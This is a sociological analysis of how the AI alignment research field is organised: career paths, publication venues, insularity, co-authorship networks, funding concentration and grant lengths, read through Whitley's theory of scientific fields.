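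Gemma Scope is harder to classify. Google DeepMind released this collection of sparse autoencoders, trained on its Gemma 2 models, in 2024. Researchers can download it like any other tool, but if they use it to explain a model's behaviour, they also rely on the claim that its latents correspond to concepts the model uses. Later tests cast doubt on that claim, so some explanations built on sparse autoencoders may be wrong. This is functional dependence in Whitley's sense, because one group's mistake undermines another group's conclusions. It also illustrates his argument that high functional dependence and high technical uncertainty do not last together. Once the DeepMind team could no longer trust what autoencoders showed, it turned to simpler methods that relied less on other people's work.

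Researchers seem to rely much less on findings from other agendas. AI control researchers, for example, could carry on as before when the sparse autoencoder results came out, because their safeguards did not depend on understanding the model's internal computations.

Alignment researchers can also ignore neighbouring fields without much penalty. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a complaint from NLP researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability take little part in mainstream academic venues, and so tend to reinvent existing methods. In a field with high functional dependence, referees would normally notice this and reject the paper or ask for revisions. The complaint comes from people who may feel overlooked, and the article gives no estimate of how often this happens. If it is common, interpretability researchers can build a reputation without knowing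 the most closely related academic literature.

The fear that someone else will publish first is another sign of functional dependence. According to Transformer, machine learning researchers have moved to preprint servers partly to reduce this risk. Alignment researchers who study the newest models probably share the worry, because several teams can notice the same odd behaviour within days of a release. A researcher developing her own theory of agency has less reason to worry, since few others would formulate her problem the same way.

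An older study suggests otherwise. *Scholarly research and information practices* (Fry, 2006) found that research communities with low mutual dependence and high task uncertainty were less successful in controlling their channels of communication and cared less about producing shared digital resources. Alignment researchers run their own forum and have produced many shared tools. However, Fry's finding concerns mutual dependence as a whole, so alignment could be an exception because its strategic dependence is high. Funding may also explain the tools, since labs and grantmakers pay people to build them, whereas the literary scholars in Kaltenbrunner's study earned little recognition for entering data.

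Functional dependence is probably low across alignment research overall. It is higher within some agendas, particularly interpretability, and wherever researchers have accepted shared benchmarks. But most alignment researchers could publish respected work without using a finding from another agenda. Theorists need colleagues' results even less, though they often borrow colleagues' concepts. A larger sample of papers could change this rating, especially if it showed that researchers often use findings from other agendas without making this obvious.

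### From a training programme to a job

Strategic dependence concerns whom a researcher must convince, and is easiest to see at the start of a career. Suppose a computer science student becomes worried about advanced AI. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the AI safety community forms and holds together, describes a typical beginning. The student joins a university group, reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and follows debates on online forums. She doesn't need anyone's approval yet, but she is already learning which problems the community considers important.

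After graduating, she applies to MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that connects early-career researchers with mentors. Applications have grown about twentyfold in three years, and according to Transformer, the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Many applicants have published little, so the programme and its mentors have to judge promise, and their idea of promise will probably include an interest in problems they think worth studying.

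Her mentor then supervises her project and strongly influences its topic. Her position resembles that of a young German psychologist under a professor, but she depends on her mentor much less. The placement lasts months rather than years, and the mentor does not control a large share of the field's jobs. If they disagree about what matters, she can look for another mentor or apply elsewhere.

She then publishes the work as a forum post or a preprint. Her mentor advises her on whether it is ready, but no referee has to approve it. Readers judge it after publication by commenting on, sharing or using it, and they are more likely to notice it if a well-known mentor is a co-author. She may also submit the paper to a machine learning conference, but the referees' decision could arrive after she has applied for her next position.

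She needs a grant to continue working independently. The grantmaker who judges her application may well ask her mentor or other alignment researchers for an opinion. Many likely grantmakers have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Donors from the same circle also fund much of the training at MATS and at another programme, ARENA. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's primary funder. The people who assess her grant may therefore have already supported the programme that trained her.

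Finally, she applies for a job at a non-profit or a frontier lab, where senior researchers assess her. Some employers prefer people they already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, had recently vetted applicants to his new team, Dovetail. He told Transformer that hiring an acquaintance is much easier because a stranger needs more checking. Transformer also reports that METR has hired former staff of frontier labs, Coefficient Giving, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

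A MATS mentor's opinion could help or hurt a student at almost every step after admission, so she has good reason to choose a problem the mentor considers important. But a researcher without a MATS mentor won't necessarily fail. She could do a doctorate, where professors and conference referees would judge her, publish several papers, and then apply to a lab. That route takes years longer, which may put off someone who expects advanced AI to arrive soon.

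### Where researchers make their reputations

Many sciences have a leading journal or conference whose referees decide what counts as good work. Alignment has no close equivalent. To compare research on AI ethics with research on AI safety in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected the ethics papers from two conferences, but they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety. They instead extended an earlier collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers whom previous surveys had identified, which meant finding much of the field through the reputations of its members.

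Alignment researchers control the Alignment Forum more directly than any other venue. It is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, an online forum for the rationalist community, whose members are interested in reasoning well and often in the risks of advanced AI. According to Transformer, people become members by earning "significant trust" from existing members. The site's advice is to produce a lot of very good alignment work and post it on LessWrong. Its moderators say that a professional job in alignment is not enough.

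This rule is an unusually clear case of reputational control, because researchers judge newcomers by their contributions rather than their employers. But membership brings no salary or computing power, and people denied it can still post on LessWrong or publish a preprint. The rule creates strategic dependence only to the extent that employers and grantmakers read the forum and treat membership as a sign of quality.

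Preprints on arXiv reach a wider readership. Researchers can post papers there before peer review, so publishing requires little approval from colleagues. Because so many people can post, a preprint alone adds little to a researcher's reputation, and readers have to find out about it in some other way.

Machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML do use peer review, with referees from all of machine learning. An alignment researcher has to show these referees, who may not care about catastrophic risk, a result that is new and technically sound. A conference paper therefore carries weight with people outside alignment, but it appears late. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, compared with three years in other fields. Reviewing has also become less reliable because overworked academics hand some of it to ChatGPT.

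Social media often determines which papers people read first. Adam Gleave, who founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, said that researchers have usually seen a conference's major papers on Twitter before the conference takes place. If researchers gain most of their reputation from attention online, they have less reason to submit their papers for review. The people with the most followers then have a good deal of influence over what others notice, even though they have no formal role as editors.

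Personal contact matters because votes, likes and unreviewed preprints are unreliable signs of competence. An employer who cannot judge a candidate from them will ask a colleague who has worked with that person. Whitley would expect this in a field with high technical uncertainty. Much alignment research takes place in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, so people who live there have more chances to meet the colleagues whose recommendations count.

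### The charge of insularity

Transformer argues that AI safety researchers have built a closed system in which newcomers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the community. Many of these researchers work in the same few buildings, and some live together or date one another. The article warns that they may mistake group opinion for truth and let a few ideas dominate their priorities. It quotes Summerfield and colleagues, who observed that most papers claiming to find scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a community already worried about scheming.

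Mechanistic interpretability is one of the article's main examples. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, many people chose their topic to please a small group of leaders and funders. But interpretability also attracts people because it has concrete problems that a newcomer can start on with modest equipment, and because its results can be striking. Google DeepMind also moved away from its more ambitious interpretability work despite that group's influence.

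The main defence of small circles is that they save time. People who know one another can share unfinished results and start a project without lengthy vetting. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, said that someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Alignment researchers also had little choice but to work with one another at first, because most academics ignored the field or considered it very eccentric for years. The article concedes that research moves quickly under this arrangement and that people often share it freely.

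Urgency is a good reason to start work before outsiders have reviewed it, but a weaker reason never to ask them. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed three reasons that non-academic safety researchers tended to give him for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they did not know how to write such papers, but neither reason is about urgency. The third, that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it, is only partly about urgency.

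The defence based on trust has a similar limit. It is easier for Altair to hire someone he knows, but this shifts some of the burden to capable strangers, who find it harder to get a first opportunity. The harm is also hard to see, because nobody finds out what the rejected applicants would have discovered.

Transformer's criticism is slightly more credible because its main funder belongs to the community it was criticising. The funding also suggests that people inside that community can criticise it publicly without losing all support. But the article relies mostly on interviews and examples, so it is better evidence of how insularity could arise than of how much exists.

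### Whether approval carries over between audiences

Alignment researchers can look for approval from several audiences, each of which offers something different.

| Audience | What its approval can bring | What it tends to value |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment colleagues | Recommendations, co-authors and standing on the forums | Progress on risks from advanced AI |
| Machine learning academics | Conference papers, doctorates and university posts | New methods and careful experiments |
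| Lab managers | Jobs, computing power and access to closed models | Work that helps the company or at least does not embarrass it |
| Grantmakers | Money for individuals, non-profits and university groups | A large expected reduction in risk |
| Governments | Posts, contracts and influence over policy | Evidence that officials can use and defend |

Alignment researchers whose colleagues respect their work also seem to do well with grantmakers, who share many of those colleagues' priorities and probably ask them for advice. That respect also helps at frontier labs, where the senior alignment researchers who assess applicants belong to much the same community. The managers above them also weigh commercial interests, so colleagues' praise may help someone get hired but not protect their project later.

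The same success has carried over poorly to academics. Krueger wrote that some claims on LessWrong lead established researchers to conclude that its users are confident and ignorant. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' earlier suspicion of alignment to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Attitudes have improved, and she now calls safety an extremely popular topic among students. This may only mean that academics respect alignment research more when it appears in a form they recognise, not that they respect forum posts.

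Grantmakers can also affect academics indirectly. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that the demand for advisers had led some NLP researchers to adopt mechanistic interpretability. They joked that students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza. An academic who changes topic for these reasons may not be convinced that the new topic is important, and it is hard for outsiders to tell.

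Government employers seem to be partly independent of the alignment community, in that they can draw on it without accepting all its conclusions. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and had worked at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a reputation in alignment can lead to an influential government post. But Summerfield and colleagues were at the UK AI Security Institute when they wrote their criticism of research on scheming. US federal funding agencies, however, have shown only limited interest in alignment research, according to Transformer.

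The public may give more weight to academic approval than to approval from alignment researchers. *The role of academia in AI safety*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that AI safety should become a respected academic field because academia is how the world distinguishes knowledge from quackery. It grants that universities are slow and bureaucratic and that peer review is often poor. If the essay is right, researchers who want to influence legislation may need academics' approval even if they can do their research without it.

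The number of audiences matters less than how independently they judge. Suppose each of *n* audiences rejects an approach with probability *p*. If their judgements are independent, the probability that all of them reject it is

*pⁿ*

If five audiences each reject half of all approaches and judge independently, the probability that all five reject a given approach is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so a researcher with an unusual idea would nearly always find support somewhere. If all five follow the same advisers, the probability is 50 per cent, the same as with a single audience. If they form two independent groups, it is 25 per cent. A researcher in a field with five overlapping audiences may therefore have no more freedom than one in a field with two separate audiences.

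In alignment, colleagues and grantmakers overlap so much that they probably act almost as one audience. Academics are fairly separate from them, and lab managers and governments are somewhere in between. The calculation also assumes that each audience can support a career alone. Academic referees can approve a paper but can't fund its author, so even an independent audience gives a researcher little freedom if it has no money to offer.

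Theorists can seek approval from fewer groups than empirical researchers can, even though their work costs less. A researcher who measures jailbreaks can offer her results to conference referees, labs and governments, while one who studies the foundations of agency may find that labs see little use for the work and few academics are interested in the question. If the theorist has no secure post, she has to convince one of a small number of people to pay for her time.

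### Co-authorship and the search for rival schools

Researchers who depend strongly on particular leaders may divide into schools, which could show up in co-authorship. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to classify each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, then linked authors who had written together. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category.

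To test whether this separation was due to chance, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors a thousand times, and separately rewired the links while keeping each author's number of links the same. Neither procedure produced as much separation. In the real network, only 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics authors could reach each other through five or fewer links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. The difference is statistically clear but not enormous.

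Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the link between the two communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but they still lay on 52.9 per cent when those labels were shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few AI researchers have very many co-authors, and it would appear however one divided the network.

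The headline figure also makes safety and ethics look more separate than they are. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 per cent counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and forum posts, which left out much of the work of the non-academic alignment researchers who are most likely to form a closed circle.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints and examined the content of papers. They used a language model to score how far each of 3,536 papers engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. They classified 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 treated the two fields as separate but compatible, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper received the lowest engagement score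 if it did not mention the other field. Fairness in hiring has no particular relevance to a narrow paper on sparse autoencoders. Without the same figure for two fields without such tensions, it is hard to know whether 95.4 per cent is high.

Whitley expects leaders in a polycentric oligarchy to fight over fundamentals. Safety and ethics researchers have done so in public, but rarely in research papers. They look more like members of two fields who ignore each other than members of two schools who compete for the same posts.

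Neither study tests for schools inside alignment. A suitable test would label authors by research agenda, check whether they write with and cite people in the same agenda more often than expected by chance, and then check whether the resulting groups have separate leaders, jobs and funding. Without the last step, ordinary specialisation could look like rivalry. Interpretability researchers and AI control researchers use different methods, so they would tend to write separate papers even if they agreed about everything.

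*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* gives some reason to doubt that such schools are strongly separated. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They share forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and they work across industry, universities and policy organisations. Moving between agendas would then be easier than moving between two German institutes of psychology. The description best fits the older core of the field, and may be less true of the academics and engineers who joined after language models became popular.

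### How strongly approval constrains researchers

This report earlier proposed judging strategic dependence by what happens to researchers when leading colleagues reject their approach. Very little often happens to established researchers. Hendrycks's criticism did not drive people out of mechanistic interpretability. Leo Gao at OpenAI and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind can disagree publicly about the field's purpose, and neither needs the other's approval, because they have different employers and enough reputation to find new ones if necessary.

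Newcomers are in a weaker position because they need a mentor, recommendations and often a grant, and the people who provide these tend to know one another. A student rejected by one mentor can try another, but if both mentors and the grantmaker agree on which problems matter, she will probably have to change topic, enter a university or leave the field.

Strategic dependence is therefore probably high for early-career researchers and for independent researchers who live on grants. It is lower for people with secure university posts and for well-known empirical researchers whom several labs would like to hire. For the field as a whole, "high" seems the better of Whitley's two values, because most people have to pass through the early stage before they can reach the freer one. This rating is less certain than the one for functional dependence because it relies heavily on interviews and on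 the structure of the career path. A survey of people who left the field could overturn it by showing that most left for better pay or because they lost interest, rather than because nobody would support their approach.

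## How concentrated funding affects the choice of problems

Most newcomers to alignment research need a grant at some point, so their freedom to choose a problem depends on how many funders might pay for it and how much those funders differ in judging proposals. Whitley expects researchers to depend more on one another's approval when a few people control the money. Whether this applies to alignment depends on how few people control its funding.

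### Who pays for alignment research outside the labs

Nobody publishes a total for alignment research alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the online grantmaking platform Manifund, has the most complete figures, but they cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training programmes. The table gives these figures in millions of dollars, as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Background |
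|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Advises wealthy donors |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Pools money from more than a dozen donors |
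| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Training organisation, partly funded by Coefficient |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | Jan Beckers, a German investor |
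| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Many donors, large and small |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | 4 | Donors to EA Funds |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Manifund added up two public lists of grants to get Coefficient's 2025 total. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion to the same work in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

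The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is much smaller, but it funds only alignment research. In its first round, it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, up to £1 million each. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, according to the government announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as backers, so this money also overlaps with the funding in the table.

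The OpenAI Foundation's figure is one of the least certain. In June 2026 its staff said they were finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November they had not published a list of these grants.

The sources of small grants have changed. Through 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. It made only 20 in 2025, and EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. By November, BlueDot had made 1,181 "rapid" grants, averaging about $3,000, and 95 career transition grants, averaging about $59,000. Coefficient handed its programme for career changers to BlueDot in September, so someone entering the field now has one fewer place to apply.

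### How concentrated the money is

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. One can do the same for funders. If the shares are s₁, s₂ and so on, the index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

and 1/H is the effective number of funders, meaning the number of equally large funders that would give the same index. If five funders provide 60, 15, 10, 10 and 5 per cent of the money, H is 0.405 and the effective number is about 2.5. Whitley did not use this index. It covers only money, whereas his idea of concentrated control also includes jobs, equipment and publication outlets.

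The results for AI safety, calculated from Manifund's figures, depend on what one counts.

| What is counted | Index | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| Money in 2025 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| The same, with Coefficient's narrower figure of $351 million | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Money expected in 2026 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| The same, without the OpenAI Foundation | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| The same, with Moskovitz's part of the SFF round added to Coefficient | 0.35 | 2.9 |
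| The same, with the Alignment Project as a separate funder | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Money in 2025, five funders with a known number of grants | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| Number of grants in 2025, same five funders | 0.32 | 3.1 |

(The last three rows for 2026 each change one thing in the estimate of 3.0.)

Coefficient provided 72 per cent of the money in 2025. It plans to give more than twice as much in 2026, but its share is expected to fall to 54 per cent because other funders expect to increase their giving faster. These forecasts can be too high or too low. Longview has taken down the page that stated its $200 million target, while SFF's main round recommended about $63 million after its organisers had predicted $14–28 million.

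Counting grants instead of dollars makes a bigger difference than any of the corrections. Among the five funders in the last two rows, Coefficient provided 89 per cent of the money but made 45 per cent of the grants. The number of grants matters more to an independent researcher who needs $50,000, and the amount of money to the head of a large non-profit. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, lists on its *Support us* page about $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 and $451,000 from SFF. SFF could hardly have replaced Coefficient if Coefficient had refused. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's principal supporters, but having several funders protects a non-profit only if it could survive losing the largest.

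The index also treats funders as independent, and they may not be. Having three funders gives a researcher little security if all three have to cut their giving at the same time. Austin Chen (2026), the founder of Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI, and asks how much safety funding would survive a crash in the value of the frontier labs. Some of the expected new money depends on the same companies. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, that the next wave of donations was waiting for two of them to go public. Anthropic had done so by late November.

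*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. At Coefficient, a typical grant needs the active approval of just one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. An applicant may therefore have to convince only two people, but if they say no, there may be no other funder with a comparable budget.

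### From few funders to similar proposals

A large funder can affect what researchers propose before it rejects anyone. In 2025 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, invited applications for technical safety research. *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide for applicants, describes 21 research areas. The call sorts them into five groups: adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, model transparency, "trust from first principles", and alternative approaches to reducing AI risks. The staff put a star beside their favourite areas and a dagger beside those where they would hold proposals to a high standard.

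Suppose a researcher would most like to study a topic marked with a dagger, but knows that a starred topic would improve her chances of funding. She might switch to a starred topic, or keep her project and describe it as a contribution to one. If she expects to apply again in a year, she also has a reason to learn the methods used in the starred area and meet the people who work in it. Other applicants reason the same way, so the funder receives more proposals on its favourite topics and may take this as a sign that those topics are promising.

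A researcher turned down by one funder can apply to another, but funders share advisers. Schmidt Sciences' advisory board on trustworthy AI includes JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, who used to lead technical safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has asked outside organisations, including FAR.AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for opinions on disputed grants. Sharing advisers is sensible when few people understand the subject, but it makes the second funder's decision less independent of the first's.

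Sometimes the funder chooses the problem first and then looks for someone to solve it. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. In September 2026 it opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. The call listed initiatives Coefficient would like to exist, with funding ranging from $200,000 to more than $200 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes soliciting proposals and incubating projects as ordinary parts of a grantmaker's job. This can fill gaps that may exist because nobody had both the idea and the means to pursue it. But it also gives a funder's staff some of the influence over priorities that researchers have in a field with strong reputational control.

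All this should raise strategic dependence. It should also lower strategic uncertainty if the funders rank problems the same way, but the evidence for that is weaker. A list of 21 areas that runs from adversarial attacks to first principles excludes very little. The stars and daggers rank the areas roughly, but two researchers working on starred topics could still disagree completely about what alignment needs most.

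### Rival agendas, regrantors and a shortage of people

Some funders back rival agendas on purpose. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, it said that independent teams should test "diverse assumptions" and develop ideas that might matter if today's dominant methods failed (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*). It also said its money would not influence how the institute selected projects, which range from cryptography to economics and cognitive science.

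Coefficient's largest grants also go to people with different ideas of how to make AI safe, which suggests that it doesn't favour a single approach. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will pursue "rigorous alignment research", and its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is known for AI control. It also gave an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

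Funding rival approaches keeps strategic uncertainty high, because the field never has to choose between them. This funding does little to reduce strategic dependence. Irving, Tsimerman and Redwood's researchers may disagree about what to study, but they all needed the same organisation to consider their approach worth funding. If the organisation's staff lost faith in one approach, supporters of that approach would have trouble finding another $70 million.

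Funders can reduce this dependence by delegating to regrantors, who each receive a budget from a donor and decide alone how to give it away. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four people gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to interpretability. The founders needed support from a few sympathetic people at the start, and needed a large funder's approval only once there was some work to judge.

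SFF delegates on a larger scale. About 40 "Speculators" can each approve quick grants from a budget of $400,000–500,000, and an applicant who receives one is guaranteed a place in the next main round. Suppose only one Speculator in twenty would support a certain unusual idea. If all 40 read the proposal and judged it independently, the probability that every one of them would turn it down is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

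so the idea would have an 87 per cent chance of finding a backer. The true chance is probably lower, because Speculators know one another and few would read every proposal. One of the four people who funded Timaeus, Evan Hubinger, works at Anthropic, and another, Ryan Kidd, helps to run MATS. Delegation to well-known members of a community increases the number of people who can say yes by more than it increases the variety of their opinions.

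SFF's grant process can still surprise the people who provide the money. In 2026 SFF's organisers expected their "Freedom" track to distribute $2–4 million, but the recommendations on it came to about $31 million, more than on any other track. But the donors did not give up all control. The company that runs the process admitted that it had declined to forward some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. SFF also withdrew one recommendation after publishing it because it found the recipient's public statements objectionable.

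A shortage of people also weakens the mechanism, since a funder that has trouble finding capable teams cannot be very demanding. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent technical projects that were ready to start. Coefficient now says it finds many opportunities it is keen to fund, but is limited mainly by staff time and expects to reject some good proposals. It also thinks there are more promising projects than people to work on them, which gives an established team some bargaining power.

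Newcomers seem to depend much more on funders than established researchers do, even though money is abundant at the top of the field. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, supported 33 of 581 applications (about 6 per cent) in one funding round. A fund for research on corrigible AI systems, which let people correct them or switch them off, supported eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Many of the rejected proposals may have been poor, but the applicants could not count on a funder being short of projects.

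### How long a grant protects a researcher

Whitley's later work with Gläser deals with authority relations, meaning who has a say in which problems researchers pursue and how to judge the results. These people and organizations can include governments, funders, employers and companies as well as scientific elites. In a 2014 chapter on institutional change, Whitley connected these relations with protected space, the time a researcher can spend on a problem without harming her career if it yields nothing publishable. A tenured professor with cheap equipment has decades, while a postdoctoral researcher with a two-year contract may have eighteen months because she needs a result before she applies for her next job.

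If this time is too short, a funder can discourage a topic without having any opinion about it. Gläser gives the example of early-career physicists who wanted to set up experiments on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter near absolute zero, and had trouble because their plans did not fit rigid grant cycles. He also suggests that researchers may not start long projects at all if they cannot produce a contribution within the required time.

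Grants in alignment are mostly short. BlueDot's Seed Grants last 6 to 12 months. A 2026 call for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, run by Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, offered funding for one to two years. Large organisations receive somewhat longer grants. The recommended grant to Redwood covers two years, and one to Epoch AI covers three.

Someone with a twelve-month grant who expects the next funding decision to take three months has about nine months to produce something persuasive. That is enough for many empirical projects. The agents that searched for fixes to alignment failures in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study finished within 48 hours, and even a careful human team can train and test small models in a few months. Nine months is barely enough for a new interpretability method, because Google DeepMind's team spent most of a year on sparse autoencoders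 before it found a convincing test of their usefulness. It is probably far too short for a new theory of agency. Short grants therefore favour empirical work even if funders value theory just as highly.

Fast decisions partly make up for short grants. BlueDot takes 5 days on average to decide on a rapid grant and 12 days on a career transition grant. If a researcher can replace her funding in two weeks, a failed project sets her back less than it would in a field where each application takes a year. But fast funding protects her only if the next grantmaker does not hold the failure against her.

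Researchers can also protect themselves by running several projects at once. Gläser mentions early-career scientists who use such "patchwork strategies" to develop new ideas. An interpretability researcher could spend three days a week on a benchmark that is sure to produce a paper and two on a less conventional project. A theorist whose problem needs long, uninterrupted thought would benefit less from splitting their time.

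When funders give to organisations instead of individuals, the heads of those organisations gain authority over the choice of problems. Coefficient made most of its grants of more than $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks in 2026. A staff researcher at a well-funded non-profit does not have to apply for grants, so she may have more protected space than an independent researcher, but the head of the organisation decides how much. She can work on her problem for years if he thinks it is important, but otherwise even a generous grant to the organisation does not help her.

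### The government patron that ended a quarrel in AI

A powerful funder has already changed how AI researchers choose problems. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) divides the history of AI research into three eras. Until the late 1980s, researchers had many theories of how to build a thinking machine. The US government gave them large grants with little oversight and let them judge their own progress through peer review and debate. They split into competing camps that could not settle their differences. When projects fell short of their early promise, funders lost patience and money became scarce.

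The government then tried benchmarking, because its officials wanted measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Researchers received a task and example data, and the program that predicted the right answers most accurately won. Two groups with incompatible ideas about language, for instance, no longer had to agree on what understanding a sentence meant, because they could both transcribe the same recordings and count the errors.

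Koch and Peterson call this formal evaluation. In organic evaluation, by contrast, scientists slowly decide what a result is worth by weighing its accuracy, simplicity, theoretical interest and other merits. Formal evaluation needs someone with the authority to choose one or two merits for everybody, but it gives quick and unambiguous answers. Newcomers could join the field rapidly because they did not have to master its theoretical disputes first, and funders could see what they were paying for.

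In Whitley's terms, the government lowered strategic uncertainty by choosing the tasks, and technical uncertainty by choosing how to score them. Money alone could not have lowered technical uncertainty, but the government also changed the question from whether a program understood speech to which program made fewer mistakes. Everyone could see the answer to the new question, though the original one remained unanswered.

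The field became less varied after 2012, when deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, took over. Koch and Peterson find that it displaced other lines of research, and they call the result a monoculture. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later account of the same history, argues that benchmarking and deep learning reinforced each other. Large networks excelled at accuracy, which benchmarks measured, and because nobody could see how the networks worked, researchers had little except benchmarks to judge them by. Approaches whose strength was being easy to understand or cheap to run had no comparable way to compete. Large technology companies, which could afford the data and computing power, gradually replaced the government as the main outside influence on the field.

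Koch and Peterson argue that the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it gave up its autonomy. The timing only partly supports this, since deep learning took off more than twenty years after benchmarking began. They themselves attribute its success to large datasets and better computers rather than to any major intellectual advance. Benchmarks may have helped researchers recognise and exploit a method that would have succeeded anyway.

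The first era is at least as relevant to alignment as the second. The government paid for much of the research in both, but the camps kept quarrelling until it imposed a common measure. Concentrated funding alone did not produce agreement about priorities. Alignment funders currently resemble the government in the first era more than in the second, because they give large sums to people with different theories and do not require them to compete on one score.

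A dominant funder could pay only for methods that improved scores on agreed benchmarks for sycophancy, deception and similar failures. Researchers would probably converge quickly, and outsiders could follow their progress. But a funder that wants to prevent a catastrophe can't measure success directly, as a military agency that wanted fewer transcription errors could. It has to rely on tests of weaker models, which may fail in different ways from stronger ones. Choosing the wrong measure would also do more harm, and the harm might not become visible until too late. Interpretability researchers are also trying to provide the understanding of models that AI researchers neglected while they competed on accuracy.

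### What drove interest in interpretability

Dan Hendrycks blames Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers" for the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. This is a claim about concentrated control, and it combines two causes that one can test separately: the influence of admired researchers and the influence of money.

There is some evidence for the first. Chris Olah helped found both Anthropic and mechanistic interpretability, which is a prominent part of the company's research. Neel Nanda worked with him there before creating TransformerLens and mentoring many newcomers. But Olah had published influential work on the subject at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed. People may have followed him because his work impressed them, which is how reputation is supposed to work in Whitley's account, rather than because he controlled anything they needed.

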